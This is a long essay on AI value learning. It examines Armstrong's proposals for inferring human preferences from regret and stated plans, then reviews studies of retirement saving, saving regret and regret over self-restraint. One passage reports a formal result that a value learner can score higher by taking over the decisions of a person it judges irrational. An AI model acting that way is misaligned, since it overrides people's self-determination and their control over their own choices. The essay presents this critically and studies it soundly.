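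In *Toy model #6: Rationality and partial preferences* (2019), Armstrong focuses more on the pattern of a person's answers than on any single answer. The learner explains a contradiction to the person and lets them resolve it. If the person mostly favors one side after hearing most of the relevant arguments, that side is a strong contender for their considered view. If small changes in the order of the evidence or the time to think reverse the answer, the preference is probably weak. This test detects unstable answers, but a socially approved answer could stay the same under every phrasing without being sincere. "I should save more" is probably an example.

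Another way to limit the regress is to train a lie detector on matters of fact, where someone can check the truth, and then run it on statements about values. Armstrong proposes this in *Using lying to detect human values* (2018). The method relies on a further normative assumption, that lying about values resembles lying about facts. He expects this because people have a model of their own values, so those values feel like facts to them. A commenter replied that most people who claim values they obviously lack sincerely believe what they are saying, in which case a lie detector would not flag their claims.

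### Emotions and the stories people tell

In the follow-up post, Armstrong also looks for assumptions beyond regret. He observes that people don't treat every change of preference as irrational, such as his own preference for cereal over curry on most mornings and curry over cereal at lunch. People consider it irrational when someone changes their choice for a reason that shouldn't matter, so a theory of rationality is largely a theory of which factors are irrelevant to a choice.

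Armstrong illustrates this with three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the usual version, a random number changes what people will pay. In the second, the seller first insults or compliments the buyer. The third is the same as the second, except that the exchange is broadcast to the world. Even if prices moved in the same way each time, Armstrong would call the first case a bias and the third perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. He attributes the difference to the stories people tell about themselves, in which pride and shame are real sources of preference but a random number is not.

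Armstrong therefore suggests that designers first choose the emotions and narratives they consider important and train an AI to recognise them. The AI would then use those categories to interpret people's answers and decide for itself which answers to trust. He concedes that the AI would still be learning from human answers, since people label the emotions too. He expects this approach to be more stable than letting the AI invent its own categories, but offers no experiment to support that. He also grants that other people and cultures would tell different stories.

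Impatience is hard to place in this scheme. The nearness of a payment could be an irrelevant detail, like the random number, or a legitimate circumstance, like the time of day when someone is offered curry. On AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI safety research, Rohin Shah gave hyperbolic discounting as a standard example of a bias, describing it as discounting the future more than is plausibly rational. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that someone might simply enjoy discounting that way. Calling it a bias requires an account of the sort of thing people care about, which their choices don't provide.

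### Short assumptions and a larger plan

A good account of regret might be complicated, but a normative assumption can be much shorter than the values it identifies. For example, one rule for interpreting a computer program is to find a component that scores outcomes and another that chooses actions by that score, then treat the score as what the program values. This rule can be written in a few lines even if the scoring component takes millions.

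Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show how examining an agent's internal reasoning can help identify what it wants. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging his hand from his confidence. These rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, anyone could read in the code which calculation she ran, provided the labels meant what they seemed to mean. Brains have no such labels, so writing a rule for people would require knowing how they represent what they want, though the rule could still be far shorter than a full list of their wants.

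Armstrong's later research agenda relies on such internal judgments. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes an approach in which the AI does most of the inference about preferences and people build in the right assumptions. The AI starts from many simple comparisons, each made within the mental model the person was using at the time. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a sympathetic reply, describes a plan to sort these by level, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones, and combine them from the top down into a single utility function. "I wish I were more patient" would enter on an upper level and could change how much weight the system gives to a craving for cash today.

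In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong proposes using brief hypothetical questions to find out what people think without changing it. Each question has to be short enough to leave the person much as they were, and the first of its kind they have been asked in perhaps a week. Nobody could ask them all, so an AI would estimate the answers. Armstrong expects some answers to contradict each other depending on phrasing and timing. When a reader asked whether the questions would reveal hidden preferences or force people to make up new ones, he replied that they would do a bit of both. In *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, he accepts that any way of resolving the contradictions will be contentious, and argues for writing one down so that others can criticise it.

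### A saver who says "I should have waited"

A saver might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but pick $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. If she says "I should have waited" the day after taking the $100, her words conflict with her first choice. Shah (2018), in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, suggested assuming that speech and actions mostly reflect the same values, with rules for when they don't, but knew of no work at the time that tried to resolve such conflicts.

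Suppose the learner knows only her first choice and her remark, and considers only Armstrong's two planners. Under the regret assumption, she values waiting. A fully rational planner would have waited, so the learner has to conclude that she is fully anti-rational, like the person who avoids the sword and then says they wanted it.

Her second choice rules out an anti-rational planner, if she also thinks the larger sum is worth a day's wait a month from now. Such a planner would have picked the $100 in 30 days, but she picked the $110. The learner needs a planner that chooses well when the money is far off and badly when it is close. A short way to write one is to multiply the value of everything that isn't immediate by 0.8. The learner then interprets her choice of the immediate cash as a mistake.

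Assuming that regret shows what a person values also doesn't rule out that the saver took the $100 because they doubted the later payment would come, since a saver with that doubt would still value $110 over $100. In his follow-up post, Armstrong distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about one's own decision, and "I should have waited" could express either. One of his examples, "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it", would be evidence that the saver did not doubt the payment.

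The saver's regret rules out the value reading only if the learner also assumes that she has one reward for all dates, or that her later reward should govern her earlier choice. If the factor of 0.8 belongs to her reward, that reward changes with the date, and by the next day it is higher for having waited. Her regret is then accurate about her reward on the day she speaks. This problem doesn't arise in the sword example, because the person's reward stays the same between receiving the gift and commenting on it.

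Asking her more questions has the same problem. Following *Toy model #6*, the learner could ask whether being able to have the money today should affect her decision. She might say yes when the cash is in front of her and no when the payment is a month away. Under Armstrong's test, this change in her answer is a sign of a weak preference, but a strong preference for the present would produce the same change.

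The verdict matters because it would justify taking over a person's decisions. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a learner that can replace a person's way of choosing with another. If the person is less than fully rational, the learner scores higher on the reward it attributes to them by taking over their decisions. They describe this as the darker side of the argument that a helpful robot shouldn't blindly obey an irrational human. They also note that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination, so it doesn't distinguish a saver who decides to wait from one the learner forces to wait.

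## Employees who said they were saving too little

In January 2001, Choi, Laibson and colleagues sent out a web survey about the 401(k) plan at a US food company with about 10,000 employees. A 401(k) is a type of retirement account into which US employees pay part of their salary. The researchers matched the answers to the plan's records to check what people said about their saving (*Defined Contribution Pensions*, 2002). Employees who said they were saving too little still had time to save more, unlike retirees who regret how little they saved.

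### From complaint to plan to action

Of the 590 employees who received the survey version about whether they saved enough, 195 gave usable answers. On average, they thought they should save 13.9% of their income for retirement. Compared with their ideal, 67.7% said their actual savings rate was too low, 30.8% said it was about right, and one person said it was too high. The survey reached only employees with internet access at work, who probably knew more about money than their colleagues.

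According to the records, employees who called their savings rate too low did contribute less, an average of 5.8% of income compared with 9.0% for those who called it about right. The plan capped these contributions at 12%, and 27% of those who called their rate too low already contributed between 9% and 12%, so some of them could not raise their contributions much.

Among employees who thought they saved too little, 35% planned to raise their contributions in the next few months, compared with 11% of those satisfied with their saving. About three-quarters of those planning an increase intended to make it within two months. But of the dissatisfied employees who planned an increase, only 14% made one in the four months after the survey. Out of every 100 employees, 68 thought they saved too little, 24 of those planned to save more, and 3 of the 24 did.

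The 14% is based on very few people. Of the 195 respondents, 67.7% is 132 people, 35% of those is about 46, and 14% of 46 is six or seven. The 95% confidence interval is therefore wide, roughly 7% to 27%. Even at 27%, nearly three-quarters of the planners would have done nothing, so the gap between intention and action was clearly large, though its exact size is uncertain.

A value learner would also need to know how many employees raised their rate without having planned to, in order to judge how strong the evidence from a stated plan is. Choi and colleagues don't report this, but they give figures from an insurance company that ran financial seminars in 2000. Of the attendees already in that company's savings plan, 28% planned to raise their contributions and 8% had done so by the end of June, compared with 5% of the employees who didn't attend. If 5% is typical of employees in general,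 the food company's employees who planned to raise their rate were perhaps three times as likely to do so as an ordinary employee. This is a rough guess, because the figures come from different firms and cover different lengths of time.

Choi and colleagues warn that it isn't clear what people mean when they say they save too little or intend to save more. They call the results "at least consistent" with the idea that employees have trouble doing what they say they want to do.

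### Four explanations for the gap

Present bias could produce this pattern. Suppose an employee has a β of 0.8 and a δ of 1, and would pay $50 to avoid the afternoon of forms needed to change her contribution rate. Doing the forms today feels like losing $50, but doing them next month feels like losing only $40. She will put them off as long as a month's delay costs her less than $12.50 in retirement, since at a weight of 0.8 that loss feels smaller than the $10 she saves by waiting. If she is naive, she sincerely plans to do the forms next month, but when the time comes she makes the same comparison again. Someone with a β of 1 gains nothing by waiting, and would do the forms at once if they were worth doing.

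That example depends on both the forms and β, so present bias and effort overlap as explanations. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) used a model of saving over a lifetime to explain why people stay at a default, the option that applies if they do nothing. The model fitted the data with a cost of about $250 for making a change, whereas earlier estimates ran to thousands of dollars. Choukhmane's explanation is that people who don't contribute now can make up for it later, so a small cost is enough to make them wait. Such a cost explains why people do nothing, but not why most of the food company's planners expected to act within two months, unless they misjudged how busy or willing they would be.

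Two other studies suggest that several causes act together. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. They concluded that people stay at a default largely because of present bias and the mental effort of thinking through savings plans. *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-in and Auto-Enrollment?* found that present bias was the most significant behavioural predictor of contributions where employers enrolled people automatically, while financial literacy was important where people had to sign up themselves. Employees at the food company also had to take an active step to raise their contributions, and some of the planners may have been unsure how much to save.

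Alternatively, the employees may never have much wanted to save more. Answering a survey didn't commit them to saving, and the question about the ideal rate asked for a figure "based on anything you may have heard or read", which invites people to repeat advice. The match between complaints and contributions doesn't rule this out. An employee who has read that people should save 14% and knows she saves 6% can truthfully answer "too low" whether or not she cares about reaching 14%. After admitting a shortfall, she may feel she ought to say she will fix it.

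Answers that commit people to nothing can still be informative when the question is concrete. Carranza, Choukhmane and colleagues (2026), in *Improving 401(k) Matches Using Hypothetical Choices*, asked people how much they would contribute under various schemes in which an employer adds money to what employees save. Predictions based on those answers explained about 40% of the variation in people's actual contributions, while demographics alone explained about 8%. However, most respondents could answer by thinking of what they already did, whereas the planners in 2001 had to predict a change in their own behaviour. The survey probably also missed many passive workers, since 90% of respondents said they would contribute even if the employer added nothing, but only 64% of eligible workers take part in plans that require them to sign up.

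Finally, an employee may mean that she would save more if she earned more. In that case her complaint is about her pay, and an unexpected bill could stop her from carrying out her plan. The 2001 survey had no question about this, but Carranza and colleagues included "unable to cover my financial needs right now" among the reasons people might give for limiting their contributions.

But low pay doesn't always keep contributions low. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied an employer whose default was close to the average ideal in the 2001 survey. Employees who stayed at 12% earned about a third less than you would expect from the pattern among their colleagues. Beshears and colleagues suggest that low earners may find it harder to make an active decision. If so, some of these employees were probably saving more than they could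 comfortably afford.

### Telling the explanations apart

Choi and colleagues also randomly assigned other employees a version of the survey without the questions about saving enough and future plans, and found no difference in what the two groups later did. Getting people to think about the shortfall apparently wasn't enough to make them act, but so few people changed their rates that the comparison could easily have missed a small effect.

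Save More Tomorrow, a programme designed by Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler, had far larger effects. Employees agreed in advance to contribute more each time they got a raise. In the first trial, a consultant offered the programme to 207 workers who seemed reluctant to save more, and 162 joined. Of those, 80% stayed through three raises, and the average contribution rate among all who joined rose from 3.5% to 11.6%. This counts against the idea that such people have no interest in saving. But the programme delays the sacrifice, removes the paperwork and takes the money from future raises, so it could have worked by overcoming present bias, reducing effort or getting around a lack of spare income.

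A better test would separate these features. An employer could offer people who plan to save more an increase that takes one click, and choose at random whether it starts with the next paycheck or in six months. On the starting date, everyone who accepted the later increase would have to confirm or cancel it, again with one click. In simplified form, the explanations predict different results:

| Main reason for not acting | Increase starting now | Increase starting in six months | When the later increase is due |
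|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias about spending | Decline | Accept | Cancel |
| Effort | Accept | Accept | Confirm |
| Lack of spare income | Decline | Accept if they expect a raise | Confirm if the raise came |
| Talk that costs nothing | Decline | Decline | No increase to confirm |

People who want to look responsible might accept the later increase and then cancel it, just as people with present bias would. Testing whether employees would pay to make cancelling harder would help identify those who foresee their own impatience, but it wouldn't identify those who are naive about it.

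### Whether people keep the higher saving

Many employers now make the change on their employees' behalf. Automatic enrolment signs people up for a plan unless they opt out, and automatic escalation raises their contributions on set dates unless they refuse. US law requires most new 401(k) plans to use both. If effort is all that stops people from saving as much as they want, we would expect them to keep these increases.

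Early results seemed to support this. At three companies that Choi and colleagues described in 2002, automatic enrolment raised participation after six months from 26–43% to 86–96%, and few people later dropped out. Choi and colleagues inferred that most employees don't object to saving for retirement.

But employees also stayed at defaults below their stated goals. Before automatic enrolment, 63% to 79% of participants at these companies contributed enough to get all the money their employer would add. Among participants hired afterwards, the share was 26% to 49%, because many stayed at a default of 2% or 3%. An employee whose ideal is 14% doesn't endorse 3% by staying at that default. By the same reasoning, staying at a 12% default is poor evidence that she wants to save 12%.

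Refusing an increase takes some effort, so refusals are more informative. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) found many of them in *Smaller than We Thought?*, which examined automatic escalation in 21 plans. On average, 43% of employees accepted the increase on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%, but mostly by counting people who hadn't opted out before the first increase was due.

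Acceptance varies widely between employers. *Do Automatic Savings Policies Actually Increase Savings?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, found first-date acceptance rates from 6% to 63% across five firms. In plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, about 60% of employees accept. The 2024 paper suggests that the increases may have been more noticeable to employees in its sample. So acceptance probably depends on how an employer presents the increase, as well as on what employees want.

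The lasting gains in saving are small. Across nine firms, Choi and colleagues estimated in 2024 that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income, and that adding escalation raised it by another 0.2%. One reason is that 42% of the money in these accounts is cashed out when people leave their jobs. Some leavers need the money, and employers could pay out balances below $1,000 without asking, so not all of these withdrawals show that people changed their minds about saving. Present bias may also explain both the saving and the spending. In a model by Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022), it leads people to put off opting out of automatic saving and later to spend what they have saved.

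The gains were also small because employees without automatic enrolment gradually raised their contributions on their own, so most of the increases under escalation would have happened anyway. Some of the planners of 2001 who had done nothing after four months may therefore have acted later. Seminar attendees who made changes mostly made them almost immediately, which is evidence against this, but those records covered only six months.

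The later studies do not directly test the 2001 statements, because they used plan records and did not ask those employees what they wanted. Asking them afterwards would raise a different problem, because Blumenstock and colleagues found that automatic enrolment changed people's attitudes to saving and made them more likely to choose to save after the study ended. If a value learner enrols someone who later says she is glad to be saving, it may have helped to create that preference.

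### What an unkept plan tells a value learner

For a value learner, inaction can be weak evidence that a stated plan was insincere, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 60% of planners sincerely want to save more, and 20% of them act within four months. The other 40% are repeating advice, and 5% of them raise their rate anyway, the same share as among the employees who skipped the insurance company's seminars. Overall, 14% act, as in the survey. Among those who do nothing, the share who are sincere is 0.48/0.86, or about 56%, slightly below the original 60%. Among those who act, it is 0.12/0.14, or about 86%.

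Inaction is weak evidence here because sincere people usually fail to act too. But the survey can't confirm the 60%, because the result would be the same if every planner were sincere and 14% of sincere people acted. The learner would need evidence from something like the one-click test to choose between these accounts.

An employee's failure to follow her plan to save more doesn't show how much she should save. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov show in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401k Plans* that the best default contribution depends on why people stick with the default. The employee's ideal of 14% might be a considered goal, a figure she once read, or what she would save on a higher salary.

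The learner can reasonably infer that an employee who said she was saving too little is more likely than an ordinary employee to welcome help with saving. That justifies asking what has stopped her and offering a small increase that is easy to accept or cancel. It doesn't justify raising her contributions without asking and treating her silence as consent, since she might leave an unwanted increase in place for the same reasons she didn't carry out her plan to save more. If she agrees to an increase that starts in six months, then cancels it when it is due, the learner has better evidence of present bias but still can't tell whether her impatience is a mistake or part of what she values.

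## Older people who wish they had saved more

Economists call the wish to have saved more earlier in life "saving regret." People in their sixties and seventies know far more about how their finances turned out than the food company's employees could. That knowledge might help them judge whether they saved enough, but it includes their good and bad luck, which can affect their answers.

Many arguments for nudging people to save assume that regret over saving too little comes from procrastination. In *Saving Regret*, Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption by surveying about 1,590 Americans aged 60 to 79 in late 2016. They used the internet panel of RAND, a US research organisation, which supplied a laptop or internet connection to panel members who lacked one.

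### The question and its wording

Without using the word "regret", the survey asked people to "think back to when you were around 45 years old" and say what they would do if they could "re-do" their spending and saving from then to now. They could choose to spend less and save more, spend and save about the same, or spend more and save less.

At first, 63.6% said they would have saved more. The survey then asked those people what they would have spent less on. Men most often named cars and vacations, and women named clothing and vacations. Anyone who couldn't think of anything to cut could switch to the answer "No way I could have cut spending. I could not have saved more." About 8% of those who had expressed regret switched, which lowered the share wishing they had saved more to 58.5%. Only 1.7% of the sample said they would have saved less.

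The follow-up was meant to reduce cheap talk, since people can easily wish for more savings when they don't have to give up a vacation to get them. To measure the effect of the wording, Börsch-Supan and colleagues gave a random half of the sample a version that asked about saving more, the same or less without mentioning spending. Regret was 5.7 percentage points more common with that version. The 58.5% combines both versions, so if the gap stayed the same after people revised their answers, about 56% of those reminded that saving more meant spending less still wished they had saved more.

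These checks each reduced reported regret by only a few points, but they were mild. Naming vacations as a possible saving also required no sacrifice, and respondents weren't asked whether the extra money would have been worth the missed vacations. A stricter question would specify the trade-off, such as spending a set amount less each month from age 45 in return for a set amount more each month now.

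Börsch-Supan and colleagues argue that the answers reflect real regret because they vary with people's finances. In the poorest quarter by wealth, 71.9% expressed saving regret, compared with 38.9% in the richest quarter. This makes it unlikely that people were answering at random or all repeating the same advice. But poorer people would also express more regret if they took the question to mean "Would you like more money now?", so the pattern doesn't rule out that the regret is only talk, as Börsch-Supan and colleagues acknowledge.

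The answers were fairly stable. About a year and a half later, 1,198 of the same people took a second survey, and 77.3% of them gave the same answer as before. Given how common each answer was, about half would have matched by chance. The second survey also asked how strongly people wished they could redo their saving, and about two-thirds of those with regret said strongly or very strongly.

### Why low savings have more than one explanation

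Someone with present bias may plan to save, keep putting it off and reach retirement with too little. A patient person can end up with the same amount by underestimating the chance of illness, unemployment or divorce. Börsch-Supan and colleagues point out that a researcher who knows only how much people have at retirement can't tell how much of a shortfall comes from each cause. They credit the point to earlier work by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson.

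Someone with a low β can save exactly as much as someone who has overlooked a risk, as an invented example shows. Two people each have $100,000 to divide between their working years and retirement. Money earns no interest, and the utility of each period is the logarithm of what they spend in it. Each faces a one in four chance of a $25,000 medical bill in retirement. One knows about this risk but has a β of 0.8, while the other has a β of 1 but has never considered the risk. Both save exactly $50,000. Someone with a β of 1 who knew about the risk would save about $54,750.

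Asking these two people about regret wouldn't tell them apart either. Suppose that, looking back, both give the two periods equal weight. If the medical bill never came, an even split was ideal, so neither regrets what they saved. If it did come, both wish they had saved $62,500, which would have left $37,500 to spend in each period. Both feel regret because of the bill, although only one of them was present-biased.

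The researchers therefore needed separate evidence about people's habits and their luck. Before asking about saving, they asked 19 questions about traits such as procrastination and planning, and analysed 12 of them. They also asked people to tick any shocks, the economists' term for surprises, that had made their finances turn out worse than expected, such as job loss, divorce or a large health expense, or better, such as an inheritance.

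### Shocks predict regret better than procrastination does

More than half of the sample reported a bad shock, and 44% reported a good one. Regret varied widely between the groups:

| Shocks reported | Share of the sample | Share with saving regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only bad | 33.2% | 73.4% |
| Both good and bad | 22.9% | 61.2% |
| None | 22.7% | 54.8% |
| Only good | 21.1% | 36.2% |

Procrastination made much less difference. Among people who sometimes put off things they should do, 58.9% regretted not saving more, compared with 59.9% of those who did so most of the time. Answers to the 12 questions about traits together explained 1.6% of the variation in regret, while whether someone had reported any bad shock and any good shock explained 7.1%. The journal version, *Saving Regret and Procrastination* (2022), describes the evidence for a link with procrastination as weak.

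We can apply Bayes' rule to these figures, as we did to the remark about the cafe. Learning that someone regrets not saving more raises the probability that they have had a bad shock from 56% to 66%. It raises the probability that they put things off most of the time or always only from 17.7% to 18.2%. A value learner that took this regret as proof of present bias would be relying on a connection that is very weak in these answers.

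Suppose a woman loses her job at 58, spends her savings and says at 65 that she wishes she had saved more. A learner that concludes she is impatient might lock away her remaining money. If she was patient but unlucky, that would leave her with less cash for the next emergency. Börsch-Supan and colleagues draw a similar distinction for governments, favouring automatic or compulsory saving if procrastination is the main cause of regret, and better information about risks and broader social insurance if shocks are the main cause.

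However, shocks probably predict regret less well than the survey suggests. The question covered events that had made people's finances "turn out worse than expected", so anyone who ticked a box was reporting some financial disappointment. People may also remember a layoff more readily when they need a reason for having little money. And whether an event counts as a shock can depend on savings, since a large repair bill may hardly affect a household that has saved a lot.

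Even if the bad shocks caused the whole difference between the groups, they would account for only about one regret in five. The figures in the table imply that regret would fall from 58.5% to about 47% without them. Börsch-Supan and colleagues estimated the effect of a bad shock at 14.5 percentage points after adjusting for people's traits, income and background, which would bring the share closer to one in seven.

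That leaves the 54.8% of people who reported no shocks and still wished they had saved more. Some may worry about the future. Among people who put their chance of ever running out of money below 25%, 47% had saving regret, and some of those with more than enough for their needs mentioned the possible cost of long-term care. Cheap talk could explain some of the rest, and so could present bias if most people have it. A trait that nearly everyone shares can make regret common without explaining why only some people feel it.

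### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Shocks can lead to regret in several ways, many of which involve no impatience. Someone may have known the risks, saved a sensible amount and been unlucky. Another person may have underestimated how often people lose their jobs or how much job loss costs. For someone else, circumstances may have changed after they made their plans, for example because long-term care became more expensive. Börsch-Supan and colleagues say they can't distinguish these cases with their data.

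A fully rational person who had saved the right amount given what they knew would not regret it, however badly things turned out. The researchers expect few people to be that strict. Many will judge their saving by the result, so their regret reflects information they didn't have at the time. For example, among people aged 65 or over, 69% of those who received a lot less than they had expected from Social Security, the US public pension, had saving regret, compared with 51% of those who received about what they had expected.

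But hardly anyone in the survey would have saved less, and 36.2% of those with only good shocks would have saved more. If people were simply adjusting their judgment to their luck, some of the lucky ones should wish they had saved less, since someone who saved for an illness that never came has more money than they turned out to need. One possible reason so few do is that people can still spend or give away spare money in old age, but can't easily make up for a shortage. Another is that saving is widely approved of, so people feel safer saying they should have saved more.

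Regret was also less common among the oldest people, reported by 41.7% of those aged 75 to 79 and 64.9% of those aged 60 to 64. Börsch-Supan and colleagues suggest that by their late seventies people know more about how their retirement is going, and may need less money than they expected. The survey compared different people at different ages, so the older group may also have had better pensions or better luck. If the researchers are right, though, a learner could get different answers from the same woman about the same decisions at 62 and at 77.

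### Regret where saving is compulsory

Singapore requires employees and employers together to pay about 37% of earnings into funds that workers can use for retirement, health care and housing. *Self-assessed Life-Cycle Saving Behavior in the U.S. and Singapore* (Rohwedder, Hurd and Börsch-Supan, 2026) compares people aged 60 to 74 in the two countries. About half wished they had saved more, and in both countries measures of procrastination explained little or none of this regret. Americans had more regret because they had been through more shocks.

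In an earlier version, also titled *Saving Regret*, Börsch-Supan, Hurd and Rohwedder (2020) found saving regret among 54% of the Americans and 46% of the Singaporeans. Among people who reported no shocks, the shares were almost the same in both countries.

That last result is some evidence against present bias as the main explanation. If present bias were the main reason people without shocks wished they had saved more, compulsory saving should prevent much of that regret, and Singaporeans without shocks should have less of it than similar Americans. The evidence is limited because Singaporeans can spend their compulsory savings on homes and medical care before they retire, and people in the two countries may answer surveys differently. The procrastination questions were also similar in both countries, so any fault in them would affect both results.

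Regret is much rarer in Europe than in the US. *Saving regrets at retirement* (Castaldo, Celidoni and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 12,200 answers to the same question, in the version that mentions spending, from people aged 59 to 79 in 15 countries. Only 14.3% wished they had saved more, and 79% would have made the same choices again. The paper suggests that differences between pension systems explain the contrast. The *Saving Regret Project*, run by the Munich Center for the Economics of Aging, notes that large public pensions and universal health insurance reduce Europeans' need to save for themselves.

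The European figure shows that people asked the same question can report very different amounts of regret depending on where they live. It doesn't show whether American regret comes from shocks or from impatience, because a generous public pension protects people from both. A learner that treated saving regret as a measure of present bias would conclude that Americans are about four times as likely as Europeans to be present-biased, when the two groups may differ mainly in their pensions.

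Castaldo and colleagues also estimated how retirement affects regret, using the ages at which each country lets people claim a pension. Taking early retirement raised saving regret by about 22 percentage points, while retiring at the standard age had no clear effect. Retiring early can be an impatient choice, since it brings leisure sooner and a smaller pension later. But earlier research had linked early retirement to financial hardship, so some of these people may have had little choice.

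### Regret after learning the odds of a long life

An experiment can show more directly whether information alone creates regret. In *Financial regret at older ages and longevity awareness*, Hurwitz and Mitchell (2025) gave some older Americans new facts about how long people live, then asked about decisions they had made years before. The 1,612 participants, whose average age was 71, came from the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey of people over 50. Hurwitz and Mitchell randomly divided them into three groups.

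One group went straight to the questions about past decisions. Another first estimated their own chances of living to certain ages. The third group made the same estimates and then heard how many out of 100 people of their age and sex would live that long. All three groups said, among other things, whether they would buy an annuity if they could do it over again. An annuity is insurance that pays an income for life, which protects people against outliving their money.

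Hearing the actual odds raised regret about not having lifetime income by 43% in relative terms. In the working version, Hurwitz and Mitchell report a 42% increase, which they calculate by dividing a rise of 10.9 percentage points by the whole-sample average of 26%. The share with this regret was 21% in the group that received no prompts, 25% in the group that only made estimates and 32% in the group that heard the odds.

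Hurwitz and Mitchell assigned people at random, so the groups should have been about equally impatient and equally lucky in the past. The interview could not change how anyone had discounted the future at 45. But a learner that treated each regret as a sign of present bias would conclude that the people who heard the odds had been more impatient. It would do better to infer that some of them had underestimated how long they might live, or had never thought about it.

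Hearing how many people live to a great age may have led some people to feel that a sensible person would want income for life, and the question mentions no specific price. But the information didn't increase every kind of regret. The share who said they had saved too little was 50% in the group without prompts and 52% in the group that heard the survival odds, and the estimated effect after adjustments was close to zero.

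The experiment is therefore good evidence that information can create regret about annuities, but weaker evidence that it can create regret about saving too little. Among people with household incomes of at least $71,000, hearing the odds did raise regret about saving too little, by 19.7 percentage points. Hurwitz and Mitchell looked at several subgroups and six kinds of regret without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so this result could be partly due to chance.

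### Do the procrastination questions measure impatience?

A defender of the usual explanation could argue that the American survey found no effect of procrastination because its questions were poor at distinguishing severe procrastinators from mild ones. Only 4.8% of respondents said they never put off things they should do, while 77.5% chose "sometimes". Saving regret was also noticeably less common among the 4.8% than among the others, at 45.9%, but there were only 76 people in that group.

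A question that measures present bias poorly can make the link between present bias and regret look much weaker than it is. Suppose 70% of people with strong present bias wish they had saved more, compared with 50% of everyone else. Suppose also that 55% of people who score high on the question have strong present bias, as do 45% of those who score low. Then 61% of high scorers and 59% of low scorers will wish they had saved more, a difference of 2 points instead of the real 20.

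The questions were also about putting off tasks in general, and someone who answers letters promptly may still spend too much. Other research does connect the two habits. *Past Negative Consequences of Unnecessary Delay as a Marker of Procrastination* cites one study in which students who procrastinated also preferred a smaller reward now to a larger one two weeks later, and another in which financial regret correlated with scores on a procrastination scale at 0.21 to 0.23. The correlation accounts for about 4% to 5% of the variation, roughly three times what the trait questions explained in the American survey, but the financial regrets were not only about saving.

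People's explanations support the reply to some extent. Hurwitz and Mitchell asked participants why they had saved too little, and 997 gave a reason. The most common were living day to day (29%) and not planning ahead (27%). Medical costs, job losses and business downturns together made up about 5%, which is surprisingly low if such shocks are the main cause of saving too little. But "living day to day" can describe a low income as well as impatience, and someone may fail to plan because they never learned how much they would need.

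The reply doesn't explain everything, because some of the questions divided the sample fairly evenly. Of those surveyed, 45% said they never settled for mediocre results and 50% said they sometimes did, yet the two groups had almost identical levels of regret. Regret differed by only 2.5 percentage points between the 44% who said they never put off difficult things and the 49% who said they sometimes did. The gap was larger, at 6.4 points, between people who never gave up before starting a task and those who sometimes did, but it disappeared once Börsch-Supan and colleagues controlled for other traits, shocks and people's circumstances.

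An even split doesn't guarantee that a question measures impatience about money. A better study would estimate each person's β in middle age from choices between dated payments, record shocks as they happened, and ask about saving regret decades later. Without evidence like that, the reply gives good reason to doubt that present bias plays almost no part in saving regret, but doesn't justify a learner in assuming that it caused a particular person's regret. If the scales are poor, we know less about how many people with regret were impatient, but the experiment on survival odds didn't use the scales and still shows that regret can have other causes.

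A learner can reduce its uncertainty by asking what happened and what the person knew at the time. The answer "I lost my job at 58" is a reason to consider insurance or easily accessible savings. "I had no idea I might live to 95" points to missing information. "I knew I needed to save more and kept putting it off" is better evidence of present bias.

People's regrets alone are not enough to show what went wrong. *Debt-related regret and well-being in people resolving problem debts* compares people by how much they blamed their own spending and financial decisions for their debts. At least one regret about spending was mentioned by 64% of those who blamed their decisions more and 50% of those who blamed them less.

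## People who come to regret too much self-restraint

Hardly any of the older Americans surveyed about their finances wished they had saved less. But in studies of everyday choices between work and pleasure, people often regret having been too sensible, especially years later. *Repenting Hyperopia* (Kivetz and Keinan, 2006) calls this excess of restraint "hyperopia", the medical word for long-sightedness, and proposes that regret over choosing pleasure fades with time, while regret over choosing restraint grows.

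Present bias alone would not produce this pattern. Once a choice is in the past, someone with a β of 0.8 who gives all past dates equal weight should judge it the same way at seventy as they did the next morning.

### Regrets about work and pleasure

In a working-paper version of the article, also called *Repenting Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz asked 63 people at an airport and in a city park to recall a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. The researchers decided at random whether each person recalled a choice from the past week or from at least five years ago, and whether it was one where they had chosen work or pleasure. Participants rated how much they now regretted the choice, from 1 (no regret) to 7 (a lot):

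| What they chose | Past week | At least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* says that people regretted pleasure more than work when the choice was recent, and that this reversed when the choice was long past. In the working paper, only the greater regret over distant work is clear. With about 16 people in each group, the gap between average regret ratings of 2.2 and 2.0 for recent choices could easily be chance. Even the highest average, 3.4, is below the middle of the scale.

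The participants also picked their own memories. If someone still remembers an evening of work after five years, it may be because they missed something special that night, such as a friend's wedding. The study may therefore compare memorable old choices with ordinary recent ones.

A second study reduced this problem by asking everyone about a winter break. A week after the holiday, 69 students thought about either that break or the previous year's. They rated three statements such as "I should have traveled more" and three such as "I should have studied more". Keinan and Kivetz subtracted the average for the second set from the average for the first, so a positive score meant that a student mainly wished they had enjoyed themselves more. The average score was −0.5 for the recent break and 0.7 for the previous year's.

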